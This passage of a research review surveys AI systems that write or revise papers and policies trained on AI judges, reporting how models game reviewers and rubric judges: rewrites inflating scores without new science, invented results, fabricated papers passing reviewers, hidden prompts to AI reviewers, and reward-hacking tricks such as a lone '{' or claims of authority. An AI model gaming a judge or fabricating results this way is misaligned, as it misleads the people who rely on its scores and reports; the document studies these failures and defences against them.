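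CycleResearcher beat The AI Scientist with both kinds of judge. But the experts read only the text, so they couldn't tell that one system had run its experiments and the other had made them up. They also didn't rate the imitation-only model or any unselected papers, so the study can't show whether training on CycleReviewer's scores improved the papers.

### Training since CycleResearcher

There still seems to be no strong example of a policy trained on an AI reviewer's scores for whole papers with real experiments. In April 2026, the survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* still used CycleResearcher as its example of using review scores to reward paper writing. Much of the later reinforcement learning work trains the reviewer instead, including work by Ryu and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues.

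Cost is one likely reason. FARS, the automated system that wrote 166 papers, spent about $1,120 on each. At that price, writing three papers for each of CycleResearcher's 4,152 reference lists would cost about $14 million.

Some projects avoid the need for experiments by choosing a smaller task. *O-Researcher* (2026) uses GRPO to train a model to write long reports that answer research questions from existing sources. A judge marks each report for comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well it follows instructions.

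*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor with real experiments. It trains a policy, Faraday, to recreate one figure removed from a published paper, within an hour and using a seventh of a GPU. The researchers avoided judges modelled on peer review because such judges are noisy and have little ground truth to work from. Faraday has 27 billion parameters and directs a much larger coding agent.

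Faraday's judge is given the original figure, the code and a full record of the attempt, and can rerun the code. It grades five things, including whether the experiment tests what the paper describes and whether the policy cheated. The reward is the average of three separate judgments. Inventing results would therefore be much riskier than it was for CycleResearcher. In one task, the coding agent tried to set a network's weights by hand when training failed, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network.

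According to this judge, Faraday beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of tasks from scientific fields outside its training data. Human experts preferred Faraday's attempt to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases, compared with about 14 expected by chance. This evidence is more limited because Falck and colleagues picked cases where the judge had already scored Faraday much higher.

They also compared rankings on the tasks where their judge disagreed most with a simpler judge. On these tasks, their judge and an expert ranked two attempts in the same order about 60% of the time. Two experts did so about 65% of the time, even with a known answer and the code available.

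### Reviewers that guide revision

Other systems use an AI reviewer to improve individual papers without changing the model's weights. *APRES* (2026) describes a system that revises existing manuscripts. In a blind comparison, most readers preferred the revised version for 287 of 364 papers.

Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, also ran new experiments. Their system revised 30 ICLR papers, 25 rejected and five borderline, over five rounds. After each round, an AI reviewer with no memory of earlier drafts wrote a new review. Each paper took about nine hours and $65.

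The average score from the reviewer that guided the revisions rose by 1.16 points, from 5.37 to 6.53. The average from the held-out Stanford reviewer rose by 0.65, from 5.50 to 6.15, so about half of the gain carried over. Both gains are calculated from each paper's best revision, which exaggerates the improvement.

The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself. This is partly because Vats and colleagues told it to keep each paper's central contribution. The result still suggests that reviewer feedback is most useful once somebody has chosen a good idea.

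Nam and colleagues built a more ambitious system that starts from a published machine-learning method and tries to improve it. The system tests its ideas in real experiments and drafts a paper, which ScholarPeer reviews. If the score is below 8, the system runs further experiments to answer the criticisms and revises the draft. The table shows the results for 49 papers, with the Stanford reviewer as the held-out judge.

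| Rounds of revision | ScholarPeer's average score | Stanford reviewer's average score | Accepted by ScholarPeer | Accepted by Stanford reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 23 | 24 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 39 | 36 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 46 | 34 |

The first round helped by both measures, although the Stanford reviewer's average barely moved. In the second round, ScholarPeer accepted seven more papers and the Stanford reviewer accepted two fewer. The drop of two could be chance, but only the results from ScholarPeer, which guided the revisions, gave any sign that the second round improved the papers. A system can therefore start to over-optimise against a reviewer within two rounds of revision, even without training.

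## Papers that raise an AI reviewer's score without better science

Nam and colleagues' system ran new experiments between reviews, so some of its higher scores probably reflected better research. Other studies have ruled that out by changing only a paper's text. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) cites a count of 18 preprints that contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Most conferences reject papers for this, and the studies below raised scores without it.

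### One automatic rewrite

Baumann and colleagues reused the 60 ICLR papers on which they had compared AI and human scores. A language model received each paper's source text and an AI review of it, then rewrote the whole paper in one pass, for about $0.25. An AI reviewer scored the new version. The team tried 24 combinations of four prompts, two writers (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewers (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5).

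After rewriting, the average score rose by 0.45 points on a 10-point scale, and the rise was statistically significant for nearly every combination of writer and reviewer. Because the papers were a random sample, the rise can't be a rebound from unusually low first scores. GPT-5.4's rewrites raised scores more than the other writer's did with all three reviewers. The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, possibly because language models give higher scores to text like their own.

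Many of the changes were stylistic. The average rewrite added 52 hedging words, such as "may", and removed 29. It added 34 emphatic words, such as "robust", and removed 23. The team also read five papers that had gained at least a point and found that most of the edits were cosmetic, but one rewrite included new results with invented accuracy figures, and another added a theorem. Some of the 0.45 points may therefore have come from fabrication, but five papers are too few to estimate how much.

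The rewrites also made the papers more alike. The average cosine similarity between their abstracts and introductions rose from 0.497 to 0.529.

### Repeated revision with the experiments held fixed

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, set stricter rules. Their system revised recent preprints drawn from a set of more than 500. It could reframe the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, and rephrase the methods and analysis without altering their facts. It could not change the data, tables, figures, equations, proofs or numerical results. After each revision, an AI reviewer wrote three new reviews, which the system used to plan the next revision. It repeated this for up to eight rounds, keeping the best version so far.

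The revised papers gained 1.21 points on average, and 75.1% of them gained at least one point. For comparison, the last column below shows the gap between the scores the same reviewers gave to accepted and rejected papers in a separate sample of 64 ICLR submissions.

| Reviewer | Score before | Score after | Gain | Gap between accepted and rejected papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 1.47 | 0.94 |
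| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 1.24 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 0.91 | 1.17 |

With both Claude reviewers, changing a paper's presentation raised its score by more than the average gap between rejected and accepted papers. Little of this gain was due to luck. Scores from repeated reviews of one paper had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.28 points, so picking the highest-scoring of eight equally good versions would add only about 0.2 points.

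The revised papers kept the same experiments but may have changed the claims. Three annotators compared 30 pairs of versions without knowing which was the original, and by their ratings only 20 pairs had the same scientific content. On a scale from 0 (different) to 2 (the same), the experimental setup averaged 1.93 and the method 1.87, but the conclusions and main claims averaged only 0.97. Yang and colleagues take this as support for their view that the science did not change, but a paper's claims are part of its science. If the revised papers claimed more on the same evidence, they deserved lower scores.

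The reviewers still detected concrete gaps, such as testing on a single dataset, and the scores of papers with such gaps levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5, just below ICLR's acceptance threshold.

### More search, higher scores

The gains of 0.45 and 1.21 points are not directly comparable because they come from different papers and mostly different reviewers. But Yang and colleagues also tried Baumann and colleagues' single rewrite, and two other methods, on some of their own papers.

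| Method | Gain with Sonnet 4 | Gain with Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the whole paper | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Repeated rewriting of the abstract only | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Repeated revision with a fixed set of tactics | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Repeated revision with tactics chosen from the reviews | 1.53 | 1.02 |

The full system gained more than four times as much as the single rewrite. The last two methods used the same number of rounds and reviews, so the difference between them came from how well each used the reviewer's feedback.

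Reinforcement learning also searches for outputs that a judge scores highly, but on a much larger scale. The revision systems start afresh with every paper, while a policy's weights retain whatever earned reward on earlier ones. A policy that writes whole papers can also change the experiments, so its scores might not stop at 5.5. For both reasons, training against these reviewers could probably raise scores further than eight rounds of revision did.

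Trying several rewordings of the abstract alone can raise an AI reviewer's score. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reworded only the abstract, about 3.5% of each paper, in 80 rejected papers, half from ICLR and half from Agents4Science. For about 38% of the papers, at least one of three kinds of rewording significantly raised the score. Each paper had three chances to pass a 5% significance test, so luck alone could produce a success rate of up to about 14%. Excluding the papers where rewording failed, the average gain was 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini.

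More search also helped on one paper for which the standard search had found no significant improvement. Li and colleagues used a search budget about 17 times as large, and the score rose by roughly another point after an earlier gain of 0.5. This is only one paper, but the result fits the pattern in the table. Rewording had less effect on 20 papers from the journal Nature Communications, where it succeeded on four for Gemini and one for GPT. Those papers are about twice as long, so the abstract is a smaller part of what the reviewer reads.

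A held-out judge would not reliably expose such gains. When Yang and colleagues had other models score the revised papers, scores rose by 0.88 points on average, compared with 1.42 from the model that had guided the revision. About 60% of the gain therefore carried over to other models, even though no new experiment supported it. The amount varied widely, and papers revised for GPT-5-mini gained only 0.13 points when Sonnet 4.5 scored them.

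### Does better writing deserve a better score?

Conferences ask reviewers to consider clarity, and clear explanation makes a paper's merits easier to see. AI revision can also produce papers that people prefer, as in the APRES comparison. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and records, cautions that a higher score for the same content shows that the reviewer is sensitive to presentation, but doesn't by itself distinguish manipulation from clearer writing.

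Baumann and colleagues agree that AI can make papers more readable, but they reply that nobody supervised these rewrites, that the changes served the AI reviewer's preferences, and that papers would still become more alike. Those are good reasons not to let AI reviewers run a conference, but they don't show that the higher scores were undeserved.

A better explanation, from Yang and colleagues, is that the reviewers changed their assessment of the science. In one case, a reviewer criticized a paper for using only two datasets. The revised paper described the same two datasets as complementary. The reviewer then praised this and softened its criticism, and the score rose from 3 to 6. Across all papers, the system kept 49% of the revisions that changed how a paper was positioned relative to earlier work, but only 28% of those that polished its prose. Most revisions combined several kinds of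 change, so these percentages don't isolate the effect of each.

The study of abstracts supports the same conclusion. Marks for soundness and contribution rose more than marks for presentation, even though a new abstract can't make an experiment sounder. The new abstracts were also no more fluent, by a rough measure of how well an older language model could predict their wording.

Neither Baumann and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues had human reviewers score both versions of a paper. That test would be the most informative one to add. If human reviewers' scores rose as much as the AI reviewers' scores did, the AI reviewers would be no easier to sway than the human reviewers they imitate.

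The objection matters less for training. Even if good writing deserves some reward, rewording a paper is far easier than running a better experiment, and the writing could determine the outcome of most comparisons between attempts with similar results.

### Papers with no experiments behind them

An older study, *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), left out the research altogether and had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers around made-up data. Each paper used one of five kinds of misleading presentation, or all five. GPT-5 got no feedback from the reviewers, so it was not searching for their weaknesses.

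Three older OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) scored the papers. The team used 200 real ICLR submissions to set two acceptance thresholds for the average score. The strict threshold was meant to roughly match the conference's 32% acceptance rate. The lenient one accepted papers with an estimated chance of at least 50% of being accepted by people.

| Kind of fabricated paper | Accepted, strict | Accepted, lenient | Integrity concern from any reviewer |
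|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| All five kinds combined | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |
| Selective comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |

Selective comparisons worked least well of the five, and those papers still passed the strict threshold about as often as real submissions.

The reviewers sometimes flagged a paper for integrity problems and still recommended acceptance. o3 gave acceptance-level scores to between 26% and 52% of the papers it flagged, depending on the kind of paper. For o4-mini the share was 50% to 100%, but those figures come from only a handful of flagged papers. Somebody at a conference might read the warning and investigate, but in training the policy receives only the score, so a warning that doesn't lower the score has no effect.

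There seems to be no published retest of these papers with newer reviewers, and the nearest evidence is mixed. Two newer AI reviewers gave very low scores to six papers by CycleResearcher, which also invents its results, but CycleResearcher was a much weaker writer than GPT-5. But Baumann and colleagues' rewrites also raised scores from GPT-5.4, which is much newer than o3. Better models should catch more contradictions within a paper, but there may be none to catch if the invented numbers are consistent and plausible.

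### How the defences performed

Jiang and colleagues tested two defences on 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. In the first, the reviewer also had to decide whether the paper contained fabricated or unsupported material and quote the evidence. In the second, it made only that decision and wrote no review.

| Model and task | Fabricated papers flagged | Real papers flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
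| o3, review and check | 81.6% | 44.9% | 67% |
| o3, check only | 98.0% | 84.0% | 57% |
| o4-mini, review and check | 0.0% | 8.0% | 46% |
| o4-mini, check only | 64.0% | 74.0% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1, review and check | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1, check only | 24.0% | 12.0% | 56% |

Guessing whether a paper is fabricated would be right 50% of the time, and the six results average 53.5%. Only o3's 67% is clearly better than chance. A training run could withhold the reward from every paper that o3 flags, but o3 also flagged 45% of the real papers. The policy could also learn to write fabricated papers that o3 doesn't flag.

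Adding the check to the review produced more warnings but did not lower scores. The share of papers with at least one warning rose from 57% to 86%, while the share accepted under the strict threshold rose from 28% to 44%. These figures combine real and fabricated papers, so they don't show how many of the extra accepted papers were fabricated. Jiang and colleagues suggest requiring a senior reviewer's approval before a flagged paper can be accepted, but they did not test this.

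Changing the AI reviewer's instructions did little to stop better presentation from raising scores. Yang and colleagues took papers revised to suit ICLR's guidelines and had Sonnet 4.5 score them under NeurIPS's and ICML's. Scores rose by 0.60 points under NeurIPS's guidelines and 0.53 under ICML's, compared with 1.20 under ICLR's. NeurIPS and ICML score from 1 to 6, a narrower range than ICLR's, so their gains are nearly as large relative to the scale.

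One proposal is to judge a paper's soundness first, from its methods, experiments and results, and to judge the writing separately. Gu and colleagues took a related precaution when judging research ideas. They had another model rewrite each idea in plain language before scoring, but the benefit was uncertain. Neither approach has been tested against a system that repeatedly revises its work to raise its score. That test matters because, as Wang and colleagues point out, an AI reviewer can look reliable on a fixed set of papers and become less reliable once authors can query it and adapt.

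In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the reviewers' criticisms were harder to influence than their praise. The reviewers saw greater strengths after 86% of revisions, but they softened their criticism after only 68% and made it harsher after the other 32%. Criticism also became harsher in 16% of the rounds where the overall score rose. A reward based only on the weaknesses a reviewer lists might therefore be harder to exploit than an overall score, but it would not be safe, since most revisions still softened the criticism.

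### What code, data and logs can reveal

Access to the underlying work helps far more than a better prompt. *The AI Scientist*'s developers needed the code and data to discover that test examples had leaked into the training set used in its successful workshop paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether four methodological faults could be detected in papers from automated research systems. Detection was close to chance with only the paper, but much better for all four faults when the code and logs were added. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* reports accuracies of 53.7% without the code and logs and 81.5% with them, for what appears to be the same audit. On a balanced set of sound and faulty work, that corresponds to a rise in J from about 0.07 to 0.63.

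Logs record every run, so they can show that a system tried many settings and reported only the best result. Code can show that a paper describes a component nobody built. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) identified fabrication in papers by AI agents partly by looking for such missing components and for numbers that differed from the saved results. Human-written papers can have similar problems. In Kim and colleagues' study of papers from Nature and its sister journals, one AI reviewer noticed that the code might not detect a type of DNA-sequencing read the way the paper described. Another criticism was also based on code, and an expert said nobody could have made it from the manuscript alone.

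*FactReview* (2026) describes a system that runs a paper's code to check whether the results support the paper's claims. In a study of 36 papers, reviewers who used its reports identified 9.4 issues per paper, compared with 5.6 without them, and spent 74% less time. The count doesn't show how many of the issues were correct, and the study didn't test the system against authors trying to deceive it.

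Authors could also doctor the files they submit. *Review the Code, Not the Story* proposes linking every claim in a paper to the code, command and log behind it, while treating the text in the repository as untrusted. This is still only a proposal, but it should be easier to apply in training than at a conference, because whoever runs the training controls the computers and can record the logs where the policy can't alter them. Accurate logs would expose invented results, but they wouldn't stop a policy from overstating the importance of real ones.

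## How models exploit rubric judges during training

A judge's mistakes can become more common as a policy trains on its scores. Goel and colleagues saw signs of this when their two judges' scores diverged after about step 120. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this increase criterion by criterion. Most of the team works at Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models.

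Their tasks were medical and science questions, not research. Most have known answers, and about half the weight in the medical rubrics goes to specific facts, such as how blood plasma changes in pregnancy. Criteria for research plans are usually less definite, so judges probably make more mistakes on them. But the training method, GRPO with hidden criteria written by a language model, is similar to the one Goel and colleagues used for research plans. The judges' mistakes also had little to do with medicine or science, which is the main reason to expect them in research too.

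### One judge for training, three for checking

The main policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Mahmoud and colleagues trained it four times, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had also used) and a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) once each in two fields. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training. Any gap between the training judge's score and the panel's therefore came from differences in how they marked the criteria.

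Before training, the team compared the two judges with the panel, and on other answers with human experts.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Match with human experts (F1), medicine | 76.3 | 80.2 |
| Match with human experts (F1), science | 74.5 | 80.1 |

The weak judge scored only 4 to 6 points below the strong one at matching experts, and this gap was a poor predictor of how differently the two would behave in training. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, about the same as the strong judge, so there is no good reason to assume that the panel is right when it disagrees with the strong judge.

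### The exploitation rate

The policy answered the same 300 test questions every 25 training steps. A criterion counted as newly credited if the training judge accepted it after rejecting it 25 steps earlier. The credit counted as incorrect if all three panel judges rejected the criterion.

exploitation rate = weight of incorrect new credits / weight of all new credits

The invented example below returns to the plan for studying screens and sleep.

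| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, step 100 | Training judge, step 125 | Panel judges accepting, step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes a comparison group | 1.0 | met | met | 3 of 3 |
| Measures sleep with a device | 1.0 | not met | met | 0 of 3 |
| Justifies the number of participants | 0.7 | not met | met | 3 of 3 |
| Gives a timetable | 0.3 | not met | met | 1 of 3 |
| Avoids treating a correlation as proof of cause | 0.9 | met | met | 0 of 3 |

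The new credits have a total weight of 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3, or 2.0. Only the sleep measurement is an incorrect new credit, so the rate is 1.0 / 2.0, or 50%. The timetable doesn't count as incorrect because one panel judge accepted it. The last criterion doesn't count at all because the judge was already making that mistake at step 100.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
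| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak judge's medical run, about two-thirds of the credit the policy had just learned to earn was wrong according to all three panel judges. For two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share also started near 39% with the same judge and rose by about 25 points. Exploitation fell with a better judge but not with a larger policy.

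Before training, wrong acceptances made up only 10.3% of the weak judge's medical marks. The starting rates are much higher, partly because they count only new credits. The judge has already credited most of the criteria that the policy meets easily, so new credits tend to be borderline cases. The rise during training is therefore better evidence of exploitation than the level.

The weak judge also looked good enough by Rad and colleagues' measure. The untrained policy met about 29% of the medical rubrics by weight, which would put the judge's J at roughly 0.6. If the judge's errors had been random, the policy should have kept improving. The panel's score for the policy's medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in 250 steps, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450 while the training judge's score was still rising.

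Results were similar on HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and stayed close to that score. None of the four main runs was repeated, so the exact step numbers could differ if they were.

### Three kinds of judging error

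Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 incorrect credits from the four runs. A language model described why each occurred, without mentioning the subject matter, and the team sorted the descriptions into three kinds. The research examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of error | Share | Criterion | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | Compares the method with two rivals and repeats each run with different random seeds | Two rivals, but one run of each |
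| Treating something implied as if it were stated | 34.6% | Explains why the sample is large enough | "We will recruit 200 participants" |
| Matching the topic but not the exact claim | 29.4% | Tests the model on data collected after its training ended | A test on data held back from the training set |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. As training went on, the policy produced more answers that triggered the kinds of error the judge already made, rather than new kinds. A team could therefore learn much about a judge's likely failures by checking a sample of its marks before training.

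Clearer instructions seem unlikely to fix the problem, because the judges' prompt already required them to accept a criterion with several parts only if the answer met all of them. Splitting such criteria should work better, because the judge then has to give a verdict on each part. The other two kinds of error are harder to remove by splitting criteria. A researcher reading the plan for 200 participants might also assume that somebody had done the calculation.

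### When the rubric leaves out what matters

Even perfect marking can't make up for an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the original model with answers from the one trained on medical questions with the strong judge. A panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

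The panel also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that criteria rewarding an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong or padded. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters during training. The policy met 42.5% of the criteria that rewarded content, up from 27.6% before training, but only 49.6% of those about avoiding something, down slightly from 51.6%. Safety disclaimers improved most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, though adding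 a stock warning takes no medical knowledge.

The judges without the rubric were still told to mark down padding and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors, which favours the original model's shorter answers. No physician compared the two models' answers, so the size of the reversal depends on how much conciseness should count. But the trained model's answers were also worse in a way that doesn't depend on that preference, since the panel found them less accurate and a separate count found more incorrect claims in them.

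A better training judge reduced the harm without removing it. The overall rating fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. (These figures come from a comparison across all four runs, so the medical one differs slightly from the table.)

For research, the omission problem is the more worrying of the two, because a held-out judge using the same rubric can't detect it. But this problem doesn't always outweigh the benefits of training. The experts in Goel and colleagues' study mostly preferred the trained model's research plans, perhaps because the team's word limit and general guidelines limited the harm.

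### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that doesn't require another judge. They call it the self-internalization gap. The policy writes ten answers to each test question with the rubric in its instructions. The team then computes the probability the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric.

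gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

Suppose the policy gives a typical word fragment in these answers a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. The gap is ln 0.40 − ln 0.50, or −0.22. If the probability without the rubric later rises to 0.45, the gap shrinks to −0.11. The policy has become more likely to write the kind of answer it would write with the rubric, even when it can't see the rubric. If the gap then starts to widen, the policy is moving away from such answers, and it is probably time to stop training.

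In all four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score could not be used to find that point, because it peaked at or near the end of every run, including the two in which the panel's score had already started to fall.

The method relies on the policy writing good answers when it can see the rubric. The untrained model did this on medical questions, scoring 0.75 with the rubric in view, twice the highest score that training achieved without it. A small model might not write a good research plan even when it can see the criteria.

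The gap also doesn't reveal what a rubric omits, because answers written to satisfy the rubric omit the same things. With the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, as it should in a healthy run. But in medicine, when the panel compared answers without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers to those of the model trained in that run.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit first

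When a judge has many weaknesses, a team with limited time needs to know which to fix. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a simple way to predict this on mathematics problems. Each judge had the correct answer and only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched it, but some judges accepted a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare statement that the answer was correct.

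A policy can't learn a trick that it never tries, and it gains nothing from one the judge rejects. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates. With 256 outputs per training step,

exposure = 256 × share of outputs with the flawed pattern × judge's false-positive rate for that pattern

This is the expected number of rewards per step for the pattern at the start of training. The table shows two of their runs, both with the same judge.

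| Run and pattern | Share of outputs | Judge accepts | Exposure | Exploited first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1: claims authority ("my advanced algorithms") | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 | yes, at step 60 |
| Run 1: claims that theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 | no |
| Run 2: claims that theorems prove the answer | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 | yes, at step 60 |
| Run 2: imitates a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 | no |

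In the first run, the policy exploited one pattern because it produced that pattern more than three times as often as the other, even though the judge accepted it less often. In the second run, the judge accepted one pattern three times as often as the other, so the policy exploited that one despite producing it less often.

In Lyu and colleagues' main experiment, the policy learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of 36 runs across seven judges. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. Predictions based only on the judge's false-positive rate would have been right in 6 of those runs, and predictions based only on the policy's habits in 2. The team also recorded predictions before training for six further runs, two of which are in the table, and all were correct.

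A judge's general accuracy didn't predict whether it would be exploited. A judge that was right on 97.9% of ordinary answers was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while one that was right on 93.3% was exploited in only one of three. Newer judges aren't always safer either. Qwen3.6-35B accepted the lone "{" on 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 1.5%.

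The experiment shows less about how often exploitation happens in practice. The policy, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, produced these patterns on its own only 19 times in 174,760 outputs, so Lyu and colleagues first taught it the patterns by mixing them into its fine-tuning examples. Three control runs without this step showed no exploitation. Exposure also covers only patterns that somebody has thought to check, and it predicts only which one takes over first. In six runs, a second pattern later became common, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first.

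### Why hard tasks are riskier

The exploitation happened only on hard problems, which the untrained policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, and not on easy ones, which it solved five to seven times.

This happens largely because GRPO gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when the judge accepts fewer of the answers to that problem. Suppose the judge accepts two of eight answers to a hard problem, and one of the two is a trick. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the trick's advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7. On an easy problem where the judge accepts five of the eight, the same trick has an advantage of only 0.8. In the actual runs, an accepted trick had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems that it had on easy ones.

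Models also gain less from tricking the judge on easy problems. The vulnerable judges accepted 61% to 67% of all answers to these problems, so a trick that works 61% of the time does no better than an ordinary attempt. On hard problems, where these judges accepted only 19% to 23% of answers, the same trick does about three times as well as an ordinary attempt.

Research tasks are probably more like the hard problems when good attempts rarely earn a reward, as in the run that produced the placeholder exploit. Starting with easier tasks or giving partial credit might make such exploits less likely, but partial credit also gives the judge more chances to reward work that only looks like progress.

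### Adding a known bias to a judge

In ordinary training, several of a judge's biases act at once, and nobody knows exactly when the policy starts to exploit any of them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by adding one known bias to a judge.

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 if the answer has the chosen feature

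An answer that scores 0.6 and includes self-praise gets a reward of 1.1, more than an answer that scores 0.9 without self-praise. Wang and colleagues tested four features with a 4-billion-parameter policy on instruction-following tasks and medical questions. The table shows the training step at which exploitation began.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction following | Medical questions |
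|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Warm closing phrases | not exploited | 68 |
| A particular layout | 301 | not exploited |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |

The policy tended to exploit a bias sooner if the favored feature was already associated with good answers. The team compared the odds of seeing each feature in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. On instruction following, the ratio of good to poor was 1.09 for the chosen words, 0.86 for the layout and 0.53 for self-praise, and the policy exploited them in that order. There are only six such cases, but the pattern makes sense because features associated with good answers become more common as a policy improves, and the bonus then reinforces them. A research judge that rewards ambitious claims could therefore be exploited early, since good proposals are often ambitious.

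A bias could still do harm even when it was discovered late. Training on medical questions with an unbiased judge raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for self-praise, training instead lowered the score from 42.8 to 36.1.

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that reads the training logs to find when exploitation began. It has access to the tasks, outputs, rubrics and total scores, but not to how much of each score came from the bonus. The best version detected exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting point were off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that looked at outputs from one step at a time missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. Self-praise in one answer can look like a quirk of style, and a monitor has to compare it with earlier answers to detect that it is spreading. A naturally occurring bias would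 probably be harder to find than a bonus that adds half a point to the reward.

### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent exploitation by ignoring a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that shortcuts are less reliable. It scores all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. An answer that relies on a trick to satisfy one criterion gains nothing from it when that criterion is dropped, while an answer that is good in many ways loses little.

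They trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the held-out judge, then scored the models on other medical questions and on ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions drawn from survey articles. ResearchQA is closer to research than the other tests in this section, but it asks models to explain existing work rather than plan new studies. These are average scores from late in training (steps 400 to 600).

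| Model and field | No dropout | 30% of criteria dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The science gains are fairly convincing, because dropout helped at all three model sizes and both dropout rates. The medical gains could easily be luck. When Yang and colleagues repeated one medical run, using the 4-billion-parameter model with half the criteria dropped, the second run averaged 23.1, slightly worse than no dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria also did slightly worse than dropping none in the one setting where they tried it, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left to describe a good answer.

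Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. The largest model's science score peaked at 67.5 without dropout, then fell by 21.5 points by step 600. With half the criteria dropped, it peaked at 69.8 and fell by 16.4. In all six rows of the table, the peak without dropout was higher than any of the late scores. Stopping at the peak would therefore have helped more than dropout did, but that requires a reliable way to find the peak. Dropout is most useful for a team that can't afford a stronger judge for deciding when to stop.

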